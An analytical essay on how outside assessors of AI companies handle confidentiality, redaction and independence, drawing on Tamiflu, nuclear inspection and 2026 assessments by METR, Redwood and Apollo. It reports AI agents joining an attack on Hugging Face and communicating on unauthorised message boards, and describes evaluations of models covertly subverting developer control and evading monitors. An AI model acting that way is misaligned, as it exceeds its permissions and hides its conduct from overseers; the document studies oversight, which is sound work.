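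How often the company changes reports also matters. If it changed only one adverse report in ten to a clean one, a clean report would still raise the chance to 0.91. Nothing in METR's accounts suggests that OpenAI had adverse conclusions rewritten as clean ones. Prior approval is still a problem because readers have to guess how often such changes happen.

Correcting facts has a very different effect in the same example. Suppose the company can get a finding withdrawn only by showing the assessor that it is wrong, and that this removes half of the 80 false alarms. A clean report then becomes slightly stronger evidence of safety. An adverse report becomes a much clearer warning, because the chance of safety after one is 0.22, compared with 0.36 when all the false alarms are included. This kind of review helps readers, so an assessor has good reason to show the company a draft.

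### Why silence can protect a company

The company may also refuse to approve a report and publish nothing. This might not protect it, because readers could assume the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), worked out when readers should do so.

They argue roughly as follows. Suppose assessors grade systems from 1 to 10, and a company can publish its true grade or say nothing. A company with a 10 will publish. Readers then know that a silent company has at most a 9, so a company with a 9 would rather publish than be taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down the scale. Only companies with the lowest grade gain nothing by publishing, so readers can infer that grade from silence.

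Readers can infer a bad grade from a company's silence only if companies cannot falsify the grade, publishing costs them little, and readers know that a grade exists. A company that can edit the report can falsify the grade. If outsiders are unsure whether a company has any information, a company with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

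With the numbers above, suppose that companies publish clean reports and suppress adverse ones. If readers know that a system was assessed, they can infer from the lack of a published report that the result was adverse. Adverse reports cover 80 safe systems and 140 unsafe ones, so the chance that the system is safe falls to 0.36. If readers think there is only an even chance that a system was assessed, the systems without a published report include 500 that nobody assessed, 400 of them safe, and only 110 with an adverse report. The chance that the system is safe then falls only to 0.72.

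The company with an adverse report has gained a lot from the presence of companies that nobody assessed. Those companies have lost a little, because readers who knew they had not been assessed would have kept their estimate at 0.8.

An assessor's freedom to say that an assessment exists is therefore very valuable. In this example, once readers know about the assessment, a company gains nothing by suppressing an adverse report, because silence and publication both lower the chance to 0.36. The assessor can announce the assessment without revealing any findings. But the announcement has to come before anyone knows the result, because if it needs the company's consent at the end, the company can choose to consent only when the report is clean.

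Silence can have innocent causes, such as an assessor running out of time or the two sides spending months arguing over a genuine secret. If one assessment in five produced no report for reasons unrelated to its findings, silence after a known assessment would lower the chance to 0.60 instead of 0.36. Announcing an expected publication date and explaining any delay would help readers identify these cases. Readers also have to notice that a report is missing, and few people keep track of unpublished reports.

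OpenAI's 2025 excerpts do not explicitly make an agreement's existence confidential, but they define confidential information so broadly that a cautious assessor might not mention the agreement. In November 2026, OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

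### The Tamiflu reviewers who refused to sign

An assessor can also reject the terms altogether. In the best-documented case, a group of medical reviewers refused a drug company's confidentiality agreement and spent more than four years getting the data by other means.

Tamiflu is an influenza drug made by Roche. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it before the 2009 pandemic, partly because health authorities believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. This belief was based mostly on a 2003 analysis of ten Roche trials, eight of them unpublished. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the analysis in its 2006 review. In September 2009 one of its reviewers, Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the data.

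*Tamiflu* (Payne, 2012) recounts that Roche first asked a reviewer of its Tamiflu data to sign a confidentiality agreement and promise not to publish the data in full. The reviewers declined for two reasons, according to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012). All the data would have been confidential, and they would have had to promise "not to disclose … the existence and terms of this Agreement". They could not see how to conduct an open review while hiding where their data came from.

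Under the second term, readers would have been in the position Dye described, unable to know that the reviewers held data they were not allowed to disclose.

The reviewers' refusal to sign a confidentiality agreement was one obstacle, but Roche also declined to supply the data because another independent group was starting a similar analysis and it feared a conflict. Roche later said that it had denied a further request because the reviewers would not sign. According to Fierce Pharma's *Roche responds to BMJ's letter*, the reviewers replied that Roche had not offered them an agreement at that point.

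Cochrane's conclusions changed as follows:

| Review | Evidence the reviewers used | Conclusion on Tamiflu |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Included Roche's 2003 analysis of ten trials | It reduces complications |
| 2009 | Published trials only | Modest effect on symptoms; the earlier finding on complications may be unreliable |
| 2012 | Parts of the study reports, plus regulators' documents | Symptoms end about 21 hours sooner; the evidence does not support earlier claims of effectiveness |
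| 2014 | Full study reports, plus regulators' comments | Symptoms end half a day to a day sooner; no good evidence of fewer complications or hospital admissions |

The reviewers made the first change before they had any new data. They dropped the eight unpublished trials because they could not verify the results, as CIDRAP reported in *Reports probe Tamiflu benefits, call for clinical data transparency*. They had signed no confidentiality agreement, so they were free to tell readers why they dropped the trials.

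In December 2009, after this review appeared, Roche publicly promised to release full study reports for the ten trials within days. It supplied about 3,200 pages in 2010, but the reviewers said that a single full report could exceed 8,000 pages (Cohen 2012, *Roche responds*). Roche answered that the pages were very detailed and that reviewing the complete data was the job of health authorities.

The European Medicines Agency then gave the reviewers tens of thousands of pages in response to a freedom of information request. Roche had not given the agency full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because the agency had never expressly asked for them. In 2013 Roche pledged to release its full reports, at first through a secure system and subject to an agreement, according to Medical Xpress (2013). The reviewers obtained the reports that year. In April 2014 they published their new review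 and made all 107 study reports public, according to Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM). Some of these reports covered a similar drug from another company.

These documents gave the reviewers information that the journal articles lacked, such as the number of trials and the serious adverse events in them. One published article mentioned no drug-related serious adverse events, while the underlying report listed ten serious events, three of them possibly related to Tamiflu. Readers could now judge for themselves Roche's reply that one of the three was a pregnancy and that an antibiotic was a likelier cause of another.

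Other researchers accepted Roche's terms, including Marc Lipsitch and Miguel Hernán of Harvard, who signed an agreement and received data, trial protocols and study reports. They concluded that Tamiflu does reduce complications of the lower respiratory tract that require antibiotics. Researchers who study Tamiflu disagree about methods, so it would be unfair to infer from this conclusion that the agreement influenced them. After the 2014 review, Roche complained that Cochrane had requested patient-level data from 77 trials but used only summary tables from 20 reports, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Tamiflu spat* (2014). A later analysis, funded by a Roche grant, again found fewer complications. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) explains that this analysis found benefits only in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, while Cochrane had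 analysed everyone who entered the trials.

By refusing the secrecy terms, the reviewers helped make it possible for anyone to read the study reports and join the argument. That would have been impossible if they had accepted the terms and kept to them. The case does not prove that the reviewers were right about the drug.

Roche has agreed to much looser terms for other research. It funded *Impact of neuraminidase inhibitors on influenza A(H1N1)pdm09‐related pneumonia* (2016), a study of influenza drugs and pneumonia, with no right to see the results or comment on the manuscript before publication. The University of Nottingham made the contract available for inspection with the commercial details removed. Roche had no access to the study's data, so it had fewer secrets to protect than an AI developer that opens its code to an assessor. Still, the case shows that a company can fund research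 without controlling the report, and that outsiders can be allowed to check the contract.

Refusing an NDA would be harder for an AI assessor than it was for the Cochrane reviewers, who could wait because the trials were over and doctors would be prescribing the drug for years. The reviewers could also request many of the same documents from a regulator that was required to answer. An AI assessor that rejects an NDA two weeks before a model's release loses the chance to influence that release, and has no US licensing file to request afterwards. It can still test the public model and tell readers which terms it turned down, unless it has already agreed to keep the offer secret.

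## Redaction, and the right to say what was removed

A company that cannot block a report may still be able to remove parts of it. The damage depends on what the company removes and whether the auditor may tell readers that something was removed. Suppose the auditor in the example originally wrote, "Staff reviewed 9 of 40 serious alarms late, so the company's claim to review every alarm within a day is false."

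If the company removes the conclusion and leaves the count, readers lose very little, because anyone can compare "9 of 40" with the promise. They would lose more if the evidence were 300 pages of logs that only a specialist can interpret.

If the company removes the count and leaves the conclusion, readers know what the auditor thinks but cannot check it, so they have to decide how far to trust the auditor. Staff may have missed the deadline once or thirty times. All the late reviews may have fallen on one holiday weekend, which would make the problem look less serious.

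The company could also delete the whole sentence and leave no sign of the deletion. Readers who see nothing about late reviews will probably assume the auditor checked and found no problem. Once people know this can happen, they have reason to doubt even unedited reports, just as unassessed companies lose some trust when others can hide bad results.

A redaction statement is the assessor's published account of whether the company removed material and how the removal affects the conclusions. It guards against silent deletion and need not reveal the confidential information. For example, "The company removed the number of late reviews, a figure that supports our conclusion" would be useless to a competitor, but a legislator who read it would know what to ask for.

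An auditor's statement about what was removed from a report can only cover material the auditor has seen. If the company never hands over its records for March, the auditor can still truthfully write that the company removed nothing important from the report. Readers therefore also need to know what the auditor could not examine.

### The National Academies' study of spent fuel

US nuclear plants keep much of their used fuel in deep pools of water. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress asked the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, to study how well this fuel was protected against terrorists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Homeland Security sponsored the study. In July 2004 the Academies' committee delivered a report that the public was not allowed to read.

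The Academies then prepared a public version and spent months arguing with the NRC about what it could include. The NRC was concerned that details in the text could help someone plan an attack, while the Academies thought the agency wanted to withhold more than security required. The NRC also disagreed with some of the committee's conclusions and told Congress so in March 2005. The public could learn of these objections a few weeks before it could read the report.

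The public version, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, came out in April 2005. The committee concluded that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that a fire in the fuel's zirconium cladding could release large amounts of radioactive material. It recommended rearranging the fuel in the pools and preparing water sprays to cool it if a pool drained.

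In a note to readers that was in effect a redaction statement, the Academies explained that this version contained every finding and recommendation in the restricted one. They had slightly reworded some and left out sensitive information that terrorists could exploit, but still considered the result an accurate summary.

The note was valuable because readers could otherwise have suspected that the restricted report contained an alarming recommendation that the NRC had suppressed. Instead, they knew the committee's full advice and could ask the NRC whether it had followed it.

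But readers could not use the note to decide who was right where the committee and the NRC disagreed. That depended partly on which attacks were plausible and what they would do to a particular pool, and the public version had to leave those details out. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which feared the same kind of fire at Diablo Canyon, later faced the same difficulty in court. "Slightly reworded" also leaves some doubt, since a change as small as "will" to "could" can weaken a claim.

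The Academies were answering a request from Congress, and no contract let the plant operators edit the text. Few assessors of AI companies have that advantage. The NRC's influence came from its authority over security information, so it could object to a dangerous detail much more easily than to an unwelcome recommendation.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under a contract that let OpenAI redact information. Their August 26 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

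OpenAI agreed at the outset that the authors could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides looked for wording that both could accept to describe the gap. In the sentence at the top, the authors state whether they think OpenAI removed anything important without an agreed description. Even if the negotiations over a description had failed, the authors could still have warned readers that the report was missing something.

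The public report describes several of its redactions. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim passages in the public one, to protect its intellectual property. The public report paraphrases other passages in curly brackets and uses a second kind of bracket where the meaning of the original was unclear. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures about the data.

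Readers can therefore tell which words came from an agent and which from an investigator. They can also compare the paraphrases with the thirty originals to see whether the tone is similar. They cannot check whether a paraphrase is accurate, or whether the other seventy-odd passages would have given a different impression.

METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the monitoring exercise they carried out at OpenAI that same summer. The terms evidently varied by agreement, even with the same company and the same assessors.

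### What the redaction statement could not cover

Much of what readers might want to know about the attack was missing for reasons other than redaction. On July 29 the authors and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

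The authors did not investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI limited the authors' review to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. Nobody outside the company had looked for findings about May, so OpenAI had none to redact.

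For the first two visits, the authors had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample likely had too many agents that joined the attack and too few that saw the message board but did not join. After the authors noted the limits of the data in their draft, OpenAI invited them back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These were selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

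To check that this set was complete, the authors drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a strong check against selective disclosure, although the copy of the board also came from OpenAI, and the authors could not retrieve data from the company's systems themselves.

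If the work had ended on July 31 as planned, the report might have carried the same redaction statement, but it would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts its authors eventually read. OpenAI provided the late transcripts voluntarily, and they strengthened the report more than any change in the redaction terms could have.

The authors' own caution is harder to deal with. They say the fear of deterring future invitations affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, and their edits after OpenAI's feedback.

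They deserve credit for admitting this, since no one could have discovered it from the text. But a redaction statement can't show readers which passages it affected. An author knows which sentences a company deleted, but when the author decides that a sharper sentence isn't worth the trouble, there may never have been a draft to compare with the final version.

### The critics and the authors' reply

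Some readers objected that OpenAI had set the questions, controlled what could be published and would decide whether to invite anyone next time. In their view, people in other industries would not call such an investigation independent. They also thought the agreement had excluded some of the most important questions, especially whether the incident was part of a pattern.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticised the method. The transcripts were so long that the authors had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and the magazine quotes Greenblatt's remark that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the quotation is accurate about a limitation that the authors themselves describe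 at length. The analysis agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other agents running on that model had used the message board.

METR says in the report that it stands by its substantive claims on the seven questions despite these tradeoffs. It describes OpenAI as very forthcoming. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to METR in some depth, and the company supplied additional data on request, along with about $400,000 in computing credits. METR took no payment. It thinks that bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating is very valuable, and that this review sets a good precedent.

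This reply defends only the claim that the answers to seven questions are sound, which the check on the transcripts makes fairly credible. It does not dispute how much control OpenAI had. The critics are right that the report cannot support a general judgement about OpenAI's safety. They could make most of their case from facts in the report itself, such as the list of excluded questions, because OpenAI had agreed to let the authors publish the terms.

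### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The redaction statement in the Hugging Face report was reassuring, but the one that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is not.

From August 12 to October 29, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own development of AI. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic. METR took no payment but used free tokens from the company.

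The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR used this right to report that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

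METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information, but METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

The public learned a lot. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised METR. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Benchmark scores alone pointed to a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

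Readers received other conclusions without much support. METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's finding is strong evidence that progress will continue if METR measured every likely bottleneck, but much weaker evidence if it only had a few conversations. Without the analysis, readers can't tell which is closer to what METR did.

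### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained further in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right tradeoff, but said the company was still assessing it. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

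This is a better argument for secrecy than most. The danger in the flood study was that a saboteur might read about a dam, while the danger here is that ordinary competitors might copy whatever works and so increase the speed that people worry about. An assessor who takes that risk seriously should not want to publish instructions.

The same redactions can be justified on safety or commercial grounds, so outsiders can't tell which was the reason in a particular case. The safety argument is also more convincing for methods than for the size of an effect. A rival could do a lot with a description of a new training technique, but less with the statement that some unnamed change had made training a certain percentage cheaper, though even that number might help the rival work out where to look. Someone would have to judge the redactions one by one, and METR, which has seen them, recorded Anthropic's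 reason without endorsing it.

METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa reports that even METR's team was not unanimous. Readers lose little by relying on a competent assessor's summary when the evidence clearly points one way, but they lose more when experts could reasonably disagree, because they get only one team's interpretation.

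Missing evidence also makes it hard to combine the conclusion with other assessments. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 0.50 chance of being true and thinks an assessor is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. One endorsement raises the probability to 0.80. A second endorsement, based on independent evidence, raises it to 0.94. But if the second assessor used the same internal data and would have made the same mistake, the probability stays at 0.80. Readers who cannot see what either assessor relied on do not know which figure to use.

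### Comparing a private report with the public one

Assessors can also use private access to check what a company has left out of its publications. METR had already been doing this for about a year. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The evidence for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review concerning Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, included a version with five passages that the public could not read.

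The comparison mattered more in November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside its main assessment. Anthropic had issued the report in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

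According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

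The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, but it would still have given readers the wrong impression because it did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was. No passage was blacked out, so readers had no visible redaction to make them suspicious. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

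Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, and the criticism appeared anyway. This is good evidence that the company did not use that right to remove unfavourable conclusions, at least here. It also shows how an assessor can help readers who will never see the private version. However, the correction came more than two months after the report it corrected, which is a long time if a company's progress has doubled in speed.

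### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, and intends to assess monitoring separately. Transluce will examine whether the safety evaluations after training are good enough. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

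*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the detailed disclosure terms that Apollo announced. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages models to subvert human control and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. In each, Apollo will explain its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

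OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

The ban on redacting unfavourable findings is useful, but the word "simply" limits it. Suppose Apollo finds that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI could have the description of the method removed because it is confidential, even if its main concern was that the finding is unfavourable. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and tell readers that the missing description was important. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments also cover oversight and dispute resolution, which would help most if a third party could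 examine disputed passages.

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that a fact is true. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weekends. Apollo could check the logs for the gap and, if it found one, publish the finding based on the logs. If it had no access to the logs, it could ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that the company had declined to attest to something relevant to its monitoring.

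This arrangement has advantages. An engineer may be wrong about the weekends, and a company takes a greater risk by signing a false statement than by letting an employee make a vague one. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, so readers at least know who is responsible if that turns out to be untrue. But the company also learns from a request for an attestation that somebody has mentioned the weekends. If only a few approved people could have known about them, the engineer may be easy to identify, and engineers who realise this may say less.

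Apollo's access has limits too. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can use relevant code and datasets, see the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can restrict this access to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. As with redactions, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

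OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Follow-up questions about confidential information have to go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

The table compares the terms of the National Academies' study with those of the three AI assessments.

| Assessment | Access | Who could redact | Whether assessors could describe redactions | What the public received |
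|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies on spent fuel, 2004–05 | Restricted security information | The Academies prepared the public version; the NRC could object to security details | Yes, in a general note | All findings and recommendations, some reworded, without sensitive details |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, but no queries to the main model | OpenAI, for any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Yes, in agreed wording, with a general statement as a backstop | Answers to seven questions, with thirty verbatim passages of reasoning |
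| METR on AI acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Over eleven weeks of internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | Main conclusions and benchmark estimates, without most of the most informative evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on conclusions and on readers' ability to check them | Two reports promised |

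The right to describe redactions does not limit how much a company may redact. The Hugging Face team and METR's team at Anthropic both had this right. The Hugging Face team reported no important gaps beyond those it had noted, but METR's team reported that most of the best evidence was missing. Apollo's terms go further by restricting the grounds for redaction. OpenAI could still remove most of the evidence if it was all genuinely confidential, leaving Apollo to tell readers how little they could check.

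### Whether this is employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements fall short of this promise, although he is glad they exist and approves of the four organisations. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can give each assessor different terms, and that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had written that outsiders would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has.

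Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, made a similar complaint. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays NPR's reporting, he thinks the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that assessors can have substantive conversations only with approved employees and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says unrestricted interviews "help you find your blind spots".

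OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations. The company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

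Apollo Research had set a higher standard for itself only weeks earlier. In September, its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires the same access employees have, because problems like the Hugging Face attack arise long before a company has a finished model to test. The next day, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed assessments that try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little without the necessary access.

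The November terms fit the second proposal better than the first. To test the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, Apollo needs the relevant training data, rewards and intermediate models, but it may not need to read everyone's messages. Limited access can be enough if OpenAI does not withhold records that would falsify the claim.

Limited access is much less suited to finding a problem that nobody has thought to make a claim about. An employee might hear about such a problem at lunch or notice it in a message to another team. METR's alignment assessment is supposed to find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. If the worst failure happened in another run, METR would have to learn of it some other way.

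The right to explain redactions helps little here. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something an employee said, but not what it would have heard from an employee it never met. It could still publish how many people it asked to interview and how many OpenAI let it interview.

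## Independence when access depends on the company's consent

An assessor can be entirely honest even if the company must approve the interviews. But the company has ways of making honesty expensive, and four questions bring most of them to light:

- Who selects the assessor?
- Who pays the assessor?
- Who can end the access?
- Who controls the conclusions?

A company that picks its assessor from 20 candidates can choose a lenient one without asking anybody to lie. If it pays the assessor, it can decline to renew the contract after a harsh report. If it controls access, it can refuse the next visit. That risk influenced METR and Redwood's judgement calls in the Hugging Face report.

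None of the four questions is about whether the assessor keeps secrets. A duty of secrecy limits who may hear what the assessor has learned, while independence depends on whether the company can influence what the assessor examines and concludes. Secrecy affects independence when a contract treats the assessor's own findings as confidential, as OpenAI's 2025 excerpts do, because the company can then control the conclusions by enforcing secrecy. Without such a clause, an assessor can guard a company's trade secrets for decades and still be independent of it. The resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are the clearest example.

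### How a resident inspector keeps secrets

The NRC hires its resident inspectors and assigns each one to a plant. Its inspection regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the operator to give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The inspectors must identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety.

The operator must also make sure that its staff and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to. For example, a supervisor who sees an inspector at the gate may not warn the control room. The plant provides a rent-free office, which must be private enough that a mechanic can talk there without colleagues seeing or overhearing.

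Nuclear plant operators bear much of the cost of their own inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget through fees and bills each operator for its resident inspectors' time. The companies that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews also fund it. But the government pays the NRC inspectors' salaries, and an operator cannot withhold the fee or take back the inspectors' on-site office because it disliked a report.

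Under a federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1905, an inspector or other government employee who discloses, without legal authority, trade secrets learned on the job can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must lose the job. The statute does not stop inspectors from telling the NRC everything they learn.

At the end of an inspection, NRC inspectors ask the operator whether any material they examined was proprietary. The NRC then writes and publishes its report. If an inspector finds that a pump failed two of its last ten tests, and learns about the vendor's secret alloy while looking into the cause, the report can include the two failures and leave out the alloy. The operator may dispute the finding, but the NRC does not need the operator's approval to publish it.

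### Whether resident inspectors get too close

An inspector who spends years among the same plant staff may start to see the plant as they do. A delayed repair looks less alarming when a competent and friendly engineer has explained it. To reduce this risk, the NRC rotates inspectors, normally after no more than seven years at a site. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn what the previous one knew, such as which pumps have a bad history.

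Inspectors have also missed serious problems at plants where they worked every day. Peach Bottom had resident inspectors while its control room operators slept on duty. At Davis-Besse, inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion in the years before workers found the damage to the reactor head. The General Accounting Office concluded in 2004 that the inspectors had not recognised how important these signs were and had not fully passed them on.

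Those failures are evidence that access and independence do not guarantee that inspectors will detect a problem. They are weaker evidence that inspectors were too close to the plant's staff, since an inspector with no ties to the staff could also have misunderstood a clogged filter. The duty to protect trade secrets also did not stop anyone from telling the NRC about corrosion.

Pressure on an inspector can also come from the inspector's own agency. In 1986 the NRC's internal investigators examined an inspector's allegation that managers in the NRC's regional office had pressed him to drop or downgrade violations at Comanche Peak, a plant then under construction in Texas. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the decision to let the Davis-Besse plant run into February 2002 instead of shutting it down for inspection by the end of 2001. He concluded that a wish to spare the owner the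 cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

These cases limit what the four questions can show. An agency can select, pay and protect its inspectors and still share the industry's view of what a shutdown is worth. But the remedy for a timid agency is a stronger agency, or a watchdog such as the inspector general. Letting inspectors disclose trade secrets would not have helped at Comanche Peak or Davis-Besse.

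### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made embedded evaluators the first step in a plan to slow the development of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access", whether or not other companies did the same. The team would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and called on governments to require other leading AI companies to match the commitment.

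Sam Altman's response for OpenAI was much shorter. He endorsed the proposal in a post on X and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A month later, OpenAI had still not presented its own plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in November.

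Both pledges were mainly about access. The companies would still choose the evaluators, and a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. Amodei pointed to a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors are regulators, so their position is closer to the NRC inspector's than to METR's. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

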